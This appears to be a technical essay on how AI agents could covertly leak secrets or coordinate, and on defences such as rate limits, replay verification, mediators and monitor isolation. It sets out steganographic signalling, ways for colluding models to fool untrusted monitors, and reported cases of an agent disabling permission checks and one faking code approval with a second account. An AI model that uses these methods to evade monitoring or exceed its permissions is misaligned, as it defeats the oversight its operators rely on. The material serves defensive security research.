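Limits on the number of messages have to cover the whole run rather than each message separately, because several messages together can leak more than the sum of what each could leak alone. Pandey and colleagues give an example in which an agent without a key learns the result of a new coin toss each round and must send one of two messages. An honest agent would send one of them two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. One round can leak at most 0.459 bits. Two rounds can leak 1.394 bits if the agent sees both tosses before it starts, about 50% more than two separate rounds could.

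The timing of a message can carry more information than its content. If a verdict can arrive in any second of a given minute, and honest verdicts arrive in each second equally often, the choice of second carries log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. The verdict itself adds less than half a bit.

In its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), the US Defense Department classed a covert channel as high-rate if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of an older computer terminal. It considered rates below one bit per second acceptable in most settings, and advised that systems should be able to record the use of channels faster than one bit in ten seconds. A channel carrying one bit per second can still leak 86,400 bits a day, enough for 337 keys of 256 bits.

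Kang and Moskowitz designed the NRL Pump at the US Naval Research Laboratory to limit leaks through timing, and described it in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). A low-security system sends data to a high-security one and needs an acknowledgement of each message so that it can resend any that are lost. The high-security system could leak information by varying how long it takes to acknowledge. The pump sits between the two, stores incoming messages and sends the acknowledgements itself, after random delays whose average follows the recent speed of the high-security system. The sender still slows down when the receiver is overloaded, but each delay reveals little. Gradual changes in speed can still carry information, so the pump reduces the leak without eliminating it, but it avoids much of the waiting that a fixed schedule would impose.

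### Limits on outgoing data at Anthropic

An operator can also cap the total amount of data that leaves a system. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who had the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Because the weights are so large, stealing them would take either a long time or a conspicuous amount of traffic, which security systems could block. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also reported that, as a side benefit, setting the limits had forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems and how.

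The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic listed them in a risk report that described the weights as "multi-terabyte". The August edition listed them again, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account on ai.rud.is. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls in that list without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the bandwidth limits have known exceptions.

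Anthropic designed these controls to stop human attackers, and placed state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside their scope. But the arithmetic is the same if an AI agent is the thief. The table assumes that the weights occupy two terabytes and compares two rates, one bit per second and one megabit per second. (Neither is Anthropic's actual limit.)

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
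|---|---|---|---|
| A yes/no fact | 1 | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| A cryptographic key | 256 | About 4 minutes | About 0.3 milliseconds |
| Two terabytes of weights | 16 trillion | About 507,000 years | About 185 days |

A rate limit that delayed theft of the weights by half a year would make no practical difference to someone sending a key. The weights would also be hard to smuggle out in ordinary replies. If a model could somehow read its own weights and hid one bit in each token, a customer who received a billion tokens a day would need about 44 years to collect all the weights.

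### A diagnosis leaked through yes/no verdicts

In the table, a yes/no fact counts as one bit, but a receiver can benefit from less. Suppose the hospital's records agent tells a supplier whether each invoice matches the treatment given, and honest verdicts are "yes" 90% of the time. The records agent also knows whether a well-known patient has cancer. The supplier's agent thinks the chances are 50/50, and the two agents share a key.

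With one verdict, they can use the key to mark it as live with a probability of 20% and as dead otherwise. If it is dead, the sender says "yes" whatever the truth. If it is live, a further key bit determines whether "yes" means cancer or no cancer, and the sender answers accordingly. To anyone without the key, a live verdict is a fair coin toss, so "no" appears in half of the live cases, or 10% of all cases, exactly as with an honest agent. The receiver learns the diagnosis for certain 20% of the time and has to guess the other 80%, so it is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

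For a longer run of verdicts, let p be the probability of the likeliest sequence, which here is "yes" every time. The receiver's best chance of guessing correctly is

1/2 + min(1/2, 1 − p).

No scheme can do better, because an undetectable sender must send the likeliest sequence with probability p. Each diagnosis is true half the time, so the probability that the diagnosis is "cancer" and the sender sends that sequence is at most 1/2, and the same holds for "no cancer". If p is above 1/2, the sender must therefore sometimes send it for both diagnoses, and the less frequent of the two cases has a probability of at least p − 1/2. The receiver can make only one guess when it sees the sequence, so it is wrong at least that often. Its chance of being right is therefore at most 1 − (p − 1/2), which equals 1/2 + (1 − p).

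If p is 1/2 or less, the agents can avoid all errors. The key selects two sequences and sets which one means "cancer" and which means "no cancer". The agents can always choose how likely each pair is to be selected so that each sequence appears as often as it would from an honest agent.

| Verdicts | Probability of all "yes" | Total entropy in bits | Best chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
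| 1 | 0.900 | 0.47 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.94 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.41 | 77% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 2.34 | 91% |
| 6 | 0.531 | 2.81 | 97% |
| 7 | 0.478 | 3.28 | 100% |

Three verdicts have more than one bit of entropy but still leave the receiver unsure of a one-bit secret, while seven are enough to reveal it. The entropy limit applies to long payloads, for which the agents would need only about 2.1 verdicts per bit. For a single secret, the most likely sequence of verdicts matters more, because the sender has to use it so often.

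The calculation assumes that honest verdicts are independent of one another and that the agents know the 90% figure exactly. It also assumes that the sender has enough fresh key and knows the diagnosis and the number of verdicts before it starts. Finally, it assumes that the monitor reads only the verdicts and nobody compares them with the files, so the sender can ignore what the invoices say. The answer depends heavily on the 90% figure. If honest verdicts were "yes" 99% of the time, the agents would need 69 of them for certainty, but if they were "yes" half the time, a single verdict would be enough.

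The leak may go unnoticed even without the assumption that nobody checks the files. A sender who ignores the invoices still gives the honest verdict 82% of the time, because both verdicts are "yes" in 81% of cases and "no" in 1%. Seven such verdicts contain about 1.3 errors on average. If the sender answers honestly on all the other invoices, an auditor who later finds one or two wrong verdicts has little reason to suspect a leak. Recomputing every verdict by replay, where possible, would be a much stronger check.

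### Why fewer bits need not mean less harm

Schroeder de Witt makes this problem into a general argument, which he calls the strategic confinement problem. He begins with a version of Lampson's problem in which the customer can't remove the channel and can only estimate its capacity. The total leak is then at most the capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. Customers often assume that this bound also limits the damage. Schroeder de Witt argues that it doesn't, from four premises:

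1. The sender and receiver are strategic. The sender considers which information would be most useful to send, and the receiver considers what the sender is likely to have meant.
2. They can agree on what a signal is about without using the channel. Their general knowledge of the world makes some question stand out to both of them, which game theorists call a focal point.
3. The confidential data answers some question that has few possible answers but serious consequences, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan. Both agents know that this question exists.
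4. The channel then has to carry only the answer. It doesn't have to carry the question or the rest of the record, so in the extreme case one bit is enough.

Agents can use whatever capacity remains to send the single most damaging fact, so halving a channel's capacity might halve the number of bits that leak but leave the worst possible harm unchanged.

Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be described as compression, but doesn't think that removes the problem. The agents already share a codebook, which information theory has always allowed for. But a compression scheme is usually designed to preserve as much of the data as possible, whereas these agents preserve whichever part will do the most damage.

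His contrast with ordinary programs is weaker. He suggests that a program with a fixed specification has no reason to leak a credit score rather than an arbitrary fragment of the record. But a dishonest programmer could write it to leak the credit score, and a customer running someone else's program already had to worry about that. Unlike such a program, a learned agent can pick the most damaging fact after seeing the data, without anyone having planned the leak. He acknowledges that earlier work on information flow separated leakage from harm, and claims only to have applied the distinction to confinement.

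His note reports no experiment of its own, so it can't show how often real agents would choose the same question. The hospital example doesn't depend on how often this happens, because the agents shared a key and could have agreed on the question at the same time.

Schroeder de Witt identifies three conditions, any one of which would allow a bound on bits to support a conclusion about harm:

- The sender isn't strategic.
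- The agents don't share enough to make a harmful fact stand out to both of them.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Rate limits can meet only the condition on capacity, and meeting it doesn't guarantee safety. Two verdicts have a total capacity of 0.94 bits, which meets the condition because the diagnosis has an entropy of one bit. Yet they raise the receiver's chance of guessing the diagnosis correctly from 50% to 69%, and a newspaper or an insurer might well act on that. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt asks for the channel to carry "almost no information" about the harmful fact, which is a safer standard.

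### How much a leak helps a guesser

Quantitative information flow is a branch of computer security that measures how much a leak helps an attacker, and it can show where Schroeder de Witt's argument applies. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) measures a leak by its effect on the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one attempt. If a channel has a min-capacity of C bits, observing it can multiply that chance by at most 2^C:

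chance after the leak ≤ 2^C × chance before it.

A channel with K possible outputs has a min-capacity of at most log₂ K, so seeing its output can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing correctly by at most K. This is because an attacker who sees nothing can pick one of the K outputs at random and guess as though it had arrived. The pick matches the real output with probability 1/K, so blind guessing succeeds at least 1/K as often as informed guessing.

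Applied to one leaked bit, the bound gives very different results for different secrets:

| Secret | Chance of guessing it before | Greatest chance after one bit |
|---|---|---|
| A 50/50 diagnosis | 1 in 2 | Certain |
| A random four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| A random 256-bit key | 1 in 2^256 | 1 in 2^255 |

One bit can reveal the diagnosis but leaves the key practically as safe as before. Schroeder de Witt is therefore right about facts with few possible answers. For secrets that are practically impossible to guess, however, a bound on bits does bound the harm, because leaking C bits multiplies the chance of guessing the secret by at most 2^C, however strategically the agents choose what to leak.

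The bound covers a single guess, but an attacker who can test guesses may make billions. If 200 bits of a 256-bit key leak, 56 bits remain unknown, and an attacker with enough computers can try every possibility. An operator should keep the total leak well below the key's length. A lifetime limit of 100 bits, for instance, would leave 156 bits unknown.

*Measuring Information Leakage Using Generalized Gain Functions* (Alvim and colleagues, 2012) extends the approach beyond guessing to attackers who choose among actions that pay different amounts depending on the secret. A leak of C bits multiplies the attacker's best expected gain by at most 2^C, as long as no action can lose money. If the attacker's best action earns £1,000 on average without the leak, a three-bit leak can raise that to at most £8,000.

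Real attacks can often lose money. Suppose a fraud against the hospital would earn £1 million if a check is off and cost the fraudster £1.5 million if it is on, and each is equally likely. Attempting it without knowing whether the check is on would lose £250,000 on average, so a sensible fraudster stays away and gains nothing. If one leaked bit reveals the check's state, the fraudster attacks only when it is off and gains £500,000 on average. No multiple of zero equals £500,000, so the bound doesn't apply.

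The same problem arises when agents use a signal to coordinate. Suppose two agents have agreed to disable a safety system, which they can do only by acting in the same minute. A hidden "now" contains very little information and reveals no confidential data, but it could be all they need to succeed. A rate limit could prevent this only by leaving the sender no choice that could carry the signal.

### Which assets rate limits protect

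Rate limits work best for secrets that are large and of little use in part. Model weights are the clearest example, since a thief who has only 1% of them doesn't have a working model. A strict limit can also protect a key, but only if it caps the total number of bits ever sent. At one bit per second, a whole 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes.

A database falls in between. If the harm is spread evenly across a million records, a limit that lets out 1% of them prevents most of the harm. But a strategic agent would leak the most damaging records first, such as those of politicians, celebrities and anyone open to blackmail, so the operator should ask how much harm the worst 1% could do.

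Rate limits do little to stop agents from leaking a diagnosis, the outcome of a vote or a company's decision to bid for a rival, or from sending a signal to begin an agreed plan. They can delay such a leak or make it less certain, as in the hospital example. A delay may be enough if the fact will soon be public, but a diagnosis could remain damaging for decades.

### Limiting what the receiver can do

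If an operator can't stop the last few bits from leaking, it can try to make them less useful. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems to limit harm directly, by working out which joint actions remain possible whatever the agents tell each other. This requires no assumptions about the channel. If a purchasing agent can spend at most £50,000 a week, colluders can't steal more than that each week through its orders, however long their hidden message is.

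An operator has to set a cap for the whole system, because colluders can divide a large action into small ones. A limit of £1,000 per order still lets an agent spend £100,000 by placing a hundred orders, and a daily limit of £1,000 per agent lets a thousand agents spend £1 million a day. Caps also restrict honest agents. A hospital facing an outbreak may need £80,000 of supplies in a week, and if that exceeds the cap, its purchasing agent would have to wait for someone to raise it.

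Agents must also be unable to bypass a cap. The *ai.rud.is* account of Anthropic's August report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Automated monitoring didn't cover these agents, and people learned of the deletion only from its effects. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, though it can't confirm this without records. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the incident. It doesn't appear to have involved collusion, but colluding agents could use the same gaps in permission checks and monitoring.

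Delaying an action gives people time to discover what is wrong with it. Schroeder de Witt observes that watching for the effects of collusion helps only if they become visible before the harm is done. If a large payment waits 24 hours, people can inspect its recipient, amount and timing before the money moves. Delay can also make stolen information worthless, as with advance news of an announcement due that afternoon. But it slows honest actions just as much, and an agent repairing a security flaw may not be able to wait a day. If the operator exempts urgent actions, colluders have a reason to make theirs look urgent.

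For actions that could do serious damage, an operator can require approval from someone outside the suspected group. Anthropic already applies this rule to employees who want access to model weights. They must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expires automatically. An operator could treat an agent's request to move money or change a safety system the same way.

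The approver has to be independent, because a rule that only requires approval from a second account wouldn't stop an agent that can create accounts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a test 122 times with models it had given internet access and stripped of their normal safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, agents took unsanctioned action against real targets in ten of the runs. One agent proposed a change to an open-source project that hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, then used a second account under its control to make it look as though someone else had approved the change.

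If a system produces 50 high-impact actions a day and a person needs ten minutes to examine each one properly, the reviews take more than eight hours, roughly one person's full-time job. Reviewers under that pressure may start approving actions without reading them. An AI could do some of the work, and in 2025 Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes in order to maintain productivity. For high-impact actions, this could bring back the collusion problem. An AI reviewer gives a yes/no verdict, and it is an untrusted monitor, meaning one that might collude with the agents it checks.

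Limits on outcomes also work only on what the operator has authority over. The hospital can cap its own purchasing agent's spending, delay its payments and review its orders, but it can't control what an outside supplier does after learning a patient's diagnosis. To protect the diagnosis, the hospital has to keep it from the agent that writes the verdicts, or take away that agent's freedom to choose them.

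## Fixing or replacing the randomness in an agent's output

Hiding an undetectable payload relies on the sender controlling the randomness in its output, and an operator can take that control away. In the greeting example, the operator's software can draw the greeting, or redraw it after the agent has sent it, so that the agent no longer decides which greeting the receiver sees.

### Replaying the draw

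A language model's software usually generates its random draws with a formula that starts from a number called a seed and computes a sequence of values that look random. In one common method, each value u lies between 0 and 1. The software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end along that range and picks the token whose stretch contains u. With four equally likely greetings, u = 0.62 falls in the third stretch, from 0.50 to 0.75, so the software has to send the third greeting, "Good morning".

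Anyone with the same model, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the calculation. If the message opened with "Hi" but the repeated calculation gives a different greeting, the declared procedure didn't produce the "Hi".

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a defence against theft of a model's weights. The attacker controls the inference server, which runs the model and returns replies to customers. By influencing which tokens the server chooses, the attacker hides pieces of the weights in the replies. A separate gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed, and a trusted verification server recomputes a random sample of the replies.

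The verifier feeds each logged reply through the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position, and checks each token against the seed. This typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently than generating the reply again one token at a time. An early mismatch doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison, because the verifier always works from the tokens the server sent.

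The attacker must not know which replies the verifier will check. If 1% of replies carry a payload, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one that does. The verifier needs a sample of 12,460 replies for the same chance of including at least 100 that do.

### Why hardware noise leaves some freedom

Honest computers don't always reproduce each other's results. They round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. The difference rarely matters, but if u is 0.4999 and rounding moves the boundary between "Hi" and "Good morning" from 0.5000 to 0.4998, the greeting changes. In the experiments of Rinberg and colleagues, noise could change only about 2% of tokens.

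An attacker can hide data in these near-ties by picking whichever token suits the payload. The verifier therefore estimates how likely noise is to have produced each token under the recorded seed, and accepts those above a threshold. If it would accept Aₜ different tokens at position t, the reply can carry at most

Σ log₂ Aₜ bits.

A position with one acceptable token adds nothing to this sum, and a position with two adds one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, the 300-token report in the previous section can carry about six bits instead of 300. An attacker could send more by searching through many possible replies for one with unusually many positions where more than one token is acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues suggest making each draw depend on a secret key and the text so far, which makes it harder for the attacker to plan ahead.

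The method was tested on four open-weight models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it cut the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in its list of contributions. If these are rates per token, a service checking a billion honest tokens a day would wrongly flag up to 10 million of them at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. The results also assume that the log is complete and that the server can't signal through timing.

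### An alarm with a lifetime limit on false accusations

A patient attacker alters only a few tokens in each reply, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many replies. The simplest policy is to raise an alarm at the first token that is both implausible under the seed and outside the model's most likely choices. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that this policy raised a false alarm against an honest server in at least 98% of runs of 250 replies for each of the four models tested. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed, because that server used only likely tokens.

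Counting mismatches isn't much better, since between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one. But honest mismatches mostly occur at near-ties, so a mismatch elsewhere is more suspicious. The researchers' method keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each response, the verifier checks whether a suspicious event occurred, such as a mismatch far from a tie. Let A be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and let q be an upper estimate of how often the event occurs in honest responses. The verifier multiplies the score by

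1 + λ(A − q),

where λ is a stake that it fixes before seeing the response.

Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 5. A response that triggers the event multiplies the score by 5.5, and one that doesn't halves it. If honest responses trigger the event 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. It behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where a gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200.

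An alarm set at 200 therefore has at most a 0.5% chance of ever flagging an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the server runs. (Their full method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "far from a tie".) The guarantee requires future honest traffic to resemble the traffic used to estimate q, so a change in customers' prompts or in the hardware could invalidate it.

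The method raised no false alarms in the tests, but its success against attacks depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed:

| Attacker | Model | Hidden bits per token | Runs detected within 250 responses | Median responses before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% | 6 to 14 |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% | 85 |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | 181 |
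| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | No alarm |

An attacker that knows the seed can find the positions where two tokens nearly tie and alter tokens only there. In OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest noise also changed tokens far from a tie relatively often, so more of the attacker's changes could pass as noise. An operator can keep the seed from the server by having a separate program hold it and make the random draws.

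Replay verification protects weights far better than it protects small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, the undetected attacker could hide 15.2 bits in a 500-token response. A yes/no diagnosis would take about 33 tokens, and a 256-bit key would take 17 responses. Two terabytes of weights would take about a trillion responses, or about 1,440 years for a customer receiving a billion tokens a day, compared with 44 years at one bit per token.

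The tests ended after 250 responses, so they don't show whether the alarm would have sounded later. They also estimated q from only 125 responses per model, which required a large allowance for noise. More data would reduce that allowance. The simulated receiver needed the server to return the probabilities of the leading tokens as well as the text. Some commercial services don't return these probabilities, which would defeat this code but not necessarily a slower one.

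### When the model itself chooses the revealing words

Both papers address an attacker who tampers with the software around a model. In most collusion scenarios, the suspected sender of hidden messages is the model itself, and replay is much weaker against it. Suppose the hospital's records agent has learned to open with "Good morning" whenever a patient has cancer. Its weights give "Good morning" a probability close to 1 for such a patient. The verifier runs the same weights on the same file, gets the same probability and finds no mismatch.

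Replay confirms that the declared model produced the message, but the model may still be passing on secrets. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour. Likewise, rerunning the records agent on an invoice would reproduce any false verdict it had given. The hospital would need a person or a trustworthy program to work out the verdict from the files in order to expose the false one.

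Controlling the seed still stops a colluding model from drawing replies until one happens to carry the right hidden bit, because the model sets the probabilities but doesn't make the draw. The sender in Pandey and colleagues' experiment chose among its own candidate replies in this way. To prevent this, Rinberg and colleagues require limits on retries and a record of each one. An agent that can call another copy of the model could choose among that copy's replies instead, so the operator has to restrict those calls too.

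Without retries, the model has to put the payload into its probabilities, where an operator can look for it by rerunning the same prompt with fresh seeds. In the greeting example, an honest agent's greeting would vary between runs, whereas the colluding records agent would write "Good morning" every time. Such repetition is only weak evidence of collusion, because honest models also give many of their words a probability close to 1.

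A more sophisticated agent could evade the test by hiding the payload in its closing phrase, using a mask computed from a shared key and the earlier words of the message. Those words change with the seed, so the closing phrase changes too, but the receiver can read them, recompute the mask and remove it. This calculation may be too hard for a model to do reliably without writing it down.

Replay also requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet has to rely on the provider to do it.

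### Allowing only one valid message

Cryptographers have designed protocols that prevent hidden messages without having to detect them. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) considers games such as poker, played over a network without a trusted dealer. The players' software has to exchange encrypted messages to deal the cards fairly. The protocol needs randomness to be secure, but that randomness lets two cheats hide information about their hands in the messages.

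Their solution is to finish all the random steps before the deal. In the first phase, the players generate every random value they will need. Cheats can hide messages in this phase, but nobody has any cards yet, so they can share only what they could have told each other before the game. In the second phase, the software makes no random choices. Once a player has chosen a bet, only one message can express it, and honest players stop the game if they receive any other.

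The players have to check each message without seeing the cards behind it, so each message comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs normally involve random choices, which could carry hidden messages, so the protocol uses a kind with only one valid proof for each statement. An accomplice who knew the secret key behind a player's proofs could still extract information from them. To prevent this, the players exchange random strings in sealed envelopes at the end of the first phase, and each player's key depends on the strings they receive. If at least one honest player takes part, no accomplice can know the key.

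Lepinski and colleagues prove that their general result requires some physically private channel, a finite game, and moves that everyone can see. If the other players saw only how many cards someone replaced, and not which ones, no collusion-free version of poker would exist. Even when all three conditions are met, a player can signal through bets, the timing of messages or a cough.

### A mediator that redraws the randomness

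Sealed envelopes have no exact digital equivalent. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) proposed adding randomness instead of removing it. All messages pass through a mediator, which re-randomises them so that "any hidden message is smothered". This also removes the assumption that the monitor only reads messages. In the greeting example, the mediator would replace every greeting with one it chose at random.

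A mediator can sometimes re-randomise a message without being able to read it. A commitment is a message that fixes a value now and reveals it later. In one standard design, the sender commits to a value m by publishing

gᵐhʳ,

where g and h are public and r is a random number. (The arithmetic wraps round at a fixed size, as on a clock.) A dishonest sender could choose r so that the published number carries a payload. The mediator draws its own random number s and multiplies the commitment by hˢ, which gives gᵐhʳ⁺ˢ. The new commitment still contains m, but r + s is uniformly random whatever r was, so the payload is gone. When the sender later reveals m and r, the mediator passes on m and r + s.

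A dishonest mediator can help the parties collude, but it can't break the privacy or correctness that the protocol would otherwise provide. Parties can also signal by choosing when to quit, which can carry about six bits in a protocol of 64 rounds. *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to one bit and extended the approach to any joint computation. When a party quits, the mediator substitutes dummy messages, so the others learn only at the end that somebody has quit.

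They give the example of an auction held by Maccabi, an Israeli health fund. Bidders sat in separate rooms without phones while an auctioneer walked between them, reporting results and collecting bids. A server could take the auctioneer's place.

In 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about tampering with hardware and cryptographic standards, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* addressed the related problem of compromised computers. A reverse firewall sits between a user's computer and the outside world and modifies the messages passing through. It must not break a working protocol, and it must preserve the protocol's security and stop the computer from leaking secrets even if the computer is compromised. The firewall holds none of the user's secrets, and several can be chained so that only one needs to work correctly.

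An operator could place such a firewall in front of its own agent without controlling anyone else's, whereas a mediator has to handle every party's messages. However, *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen) notes that work on reverse firewalls typically assumes that a compromised device still does its normal job. A colluding agent might break this assumption by doing its job badly on purpose.

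### Payloads in the meaning of free text

These cryptographic methods work because a precise specification defines which messages are equivalent. The mediator can replace any message with a random equivalent, and the honest recipient loses nothing.

Let S be everything a message has to convey. If the mediator writes its version using only S and its own randomness, the entropy limit applies to S instead of the agent's wording, so a hidden payload can't exceed H(S) bits. For a greeting that only has to be polite, H(S) is zero. For the hospital's invoice verdicts, it is 0.47 bits, because the mediator can change the wording but must keep the "yes" or "no". A free-text report can convey far more, so H(S) may be large.

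*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) includes instructions for a language model acting as such a mediator. The model has to replace the wording, sentence structure, punctuation and spacing, but keep every fact, claim, nuance and hedge. This would remove a message spelled out in the first letters of sentences.

But suppose the records agent can include or omit each of ten true but optional remarks in a report. Its choices can carry ten bits, and a faithful rewrite preserves all ten bits. The mediator could remove the optional remarks, but it would have to know which ones the reader doesn't need.

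In *Despite Instructions*, rewriting cut the recovery of hidden messages from 98.8% to 45% for agents with an established code. Agents whose messages were rewritten from the start still learned to communicate. Some rewrites also changed facts, which may disrupt a message hidden in the text's meaning but misleads honest readers.

Rewriting also adds a model call to every message, and it is unsuitable where the exact words matter, as in contracts and quotations. The rewriting model could itself collude, since it now chooses the wording. For structured content, an ordinary program is safer. It can sort a list or format code in a standard way, so the agent no longer controls the order or layout, though it still chooses the items and designs the code.

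A message hidden in an agent's choice of facts can survive even a perfect rewrite, but the receiver can read the message only if it knows what that choice stands for.

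## Denying colluders the context they share

A receiver can't use a hidden message without knowing how to interpret it. Colluders therefore rely on shared context, which is anything they have in common that helps them agree on a code. An operator who can't detect hidden messages can still try to limit the agents' shared context so that they can't use them.

### What colluders may have in common

| Shared context | What it gives colluders | How an operator can remove it |
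|---|---|---|
| A secret key | A code that nobody else can read | Start each agent from a state the operator prepared |
| Memory of past exchanges | A code learned through practice | Clear memory between tasks |
| A private workspace | A place to leave keys, notes or software | Give each agent its own files |
| Identical weights | The same habits and preferences | Use different models |
| Common training data | The same conventions and published methods | Hard to remove, because large models learn from overlapping text |
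| Knowledge of who the partner is | Confidence that the reader will cooperate | Hide who wrote each message and who will read it |

A random key protects colluders best, because nobody can work it out from the model or its instructions. The weights protect them less, since anyone with a copy can study the model's tendencies, and published methods are available to everyone.

Conventions that agents pick up by training together fall in between. Schroeder de Witt points out that cooperative tasks usually have several equally good conventions, and that which one the agents adopt depends on chance events in training. An outsider who can't repeat the training generally can't predict or reproduce the convention.

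Colluders also benefit from knowing who their partner is. An agent can safely send an undetectable signal, but if it doesn't know whether its reader is a willing accomplice, an honest model or a person, it takes a risk each time it misbehaves in the hope of an accomplice's help.

### The choice facing an untrusted monitor

If an operator's trusted models aren't capable enough to judge the work and people are too slow, the operator may have to use an untrusted monitor, which might collude with the agents it checks.

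Suppose the hospital has an AI monitor review the purchasing agent's orders, and the agent inflates some of them to favour a supplier. The hospital can test the monitor by inflating a few orders itself, so it would soon catch a monitor that approved every inflated order instead of reporting it. To collude safely, the monitor has to tell the agent's inflated orders from the tests. It could do this if the agent hid a signal in the wording of its orders.

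Let p be the probability that an inflated order with the signal comes from the accomplice. Approving such an order gains the monitor G, and approving a test costs it L. Approval pays on average only if pG > (1 − p)L, which is the same as

p > L / (G + L).

If the penalty for getting caught is nine times the gain from success, the monitor benefits on average from colluding only when the chance that an inflated order comes from its accomplice, and is not a test, is above 90%. Suppose that nine in ten inflated orders are tests, and that the accomplice puts the signal in every inflated order it sends.

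| How often tests carry the signal | Chance that a signalled order is the accomplice's | Better choice for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Always, because the hospital copies it | 10% | Report |
| 1 time in 20, by coincidence | 69% | Report |
| 1 time in a million, by coincidence | Over 99.99% | Approve |

With a secret key and enough entropy, the accomplice can make the signal very rare without making its orders look unusual to anyone else. Without a key, it has to use a pattern that the hospital might copy. The argument doesn't require real figures for G and L, because a monitor stays honest as long as it remains unsure, and the hospital can keep it unsure without reading any signals. This assumes that the monitor weighs gains against losses, which a real model may not do.

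### The case for isolation

The argument for isolating a monitor runs as follows:

1. To act on a hidden signal, a receiver must know something that the defender doesn't. Otherwise the defender could recognise the signal too.
2. The receiver gets that advantage either from a secret it already shared with the sender or from an exchange between them.
3. Fresh instances without memory, separate contexts, hidden authorship and random pairing remove prior secrets and make exchanges harder.
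4. An isolated monitor therefore can't reliably tell a collusive signal from ordinary text.

An instance is one running copy of a model. A fresh instance has no record of earlier tasks, so it lacks any key or code that existed only in an earlier instance's memory. With separate contexts, the agents share no instructions, notes or files except the work under review. With hidden authorship, the monitor isn't told whether a person or a model wrote that work, or which model, although a distinctive style or a file name may reveal the author.

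Random pairing stops a sender from choosing its reviewer. If one of the hospital's 50 monitors shares a key with the purchasing agent and the rest are honest, an inflated order has a 2% chance of reaching the accomplice. If each honest monitor notices an inflated order half the time, the hospital will catch about 25 inflated orders for every one that reaches the accomplice. However, random pairing makes no difference if all 50 monitors are copies of one model, equally willing to collude, and the signal depends only on habits in their weights.

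### When a third copy cancels the advantage

A receiver doesn't always need to know more than the defender. With Pandey and colleagues' public decoder, the defender's monitor can extract the same bit as the receiver, but only the receiver has reason to believe it. A receiver that knows its partner always sends something doesn't need to tell signals from ordinary text. The argument for isolation is therefore stronger for a colluding monitor that has to tell an accomplice's work from tests than for an agent that only collects leaked facts.

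Two copies of a model share weights, but a defender who runs a third copy has those weights too. The third copy cancels the receiver's advantage if it meets these conditions:

- It has the same settings, instructions, files and history as the receiver.
- The receiver holds no key or random value that the copy lacks.
- The defender can get the copy to reveal what it knows.

A copy of a dishonest monitor may lie if asked whether a message contains a signal, so the defender can watch what it does instead. Suppose the hospital restores 40 copies of the monitor to its state before it reviewed a suspicious order. It shows 20 of them the original order and the other 20 a version with the same items and prices but new wording. If 16 approve the original and only 2 approve the reworded version, the wording has a large effect on the verdict.

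This test can work even if the monitor holds a secret key, as long as the hospital copies the key along with the rest of the monitor's state. The hospital doesn't need to find the key or know how the code works. But honest monitors also respond to wording, and the original wording may have explained the order more persuasively. Forty extra reviews per order would also be too expensive for more than a small sample of orders.

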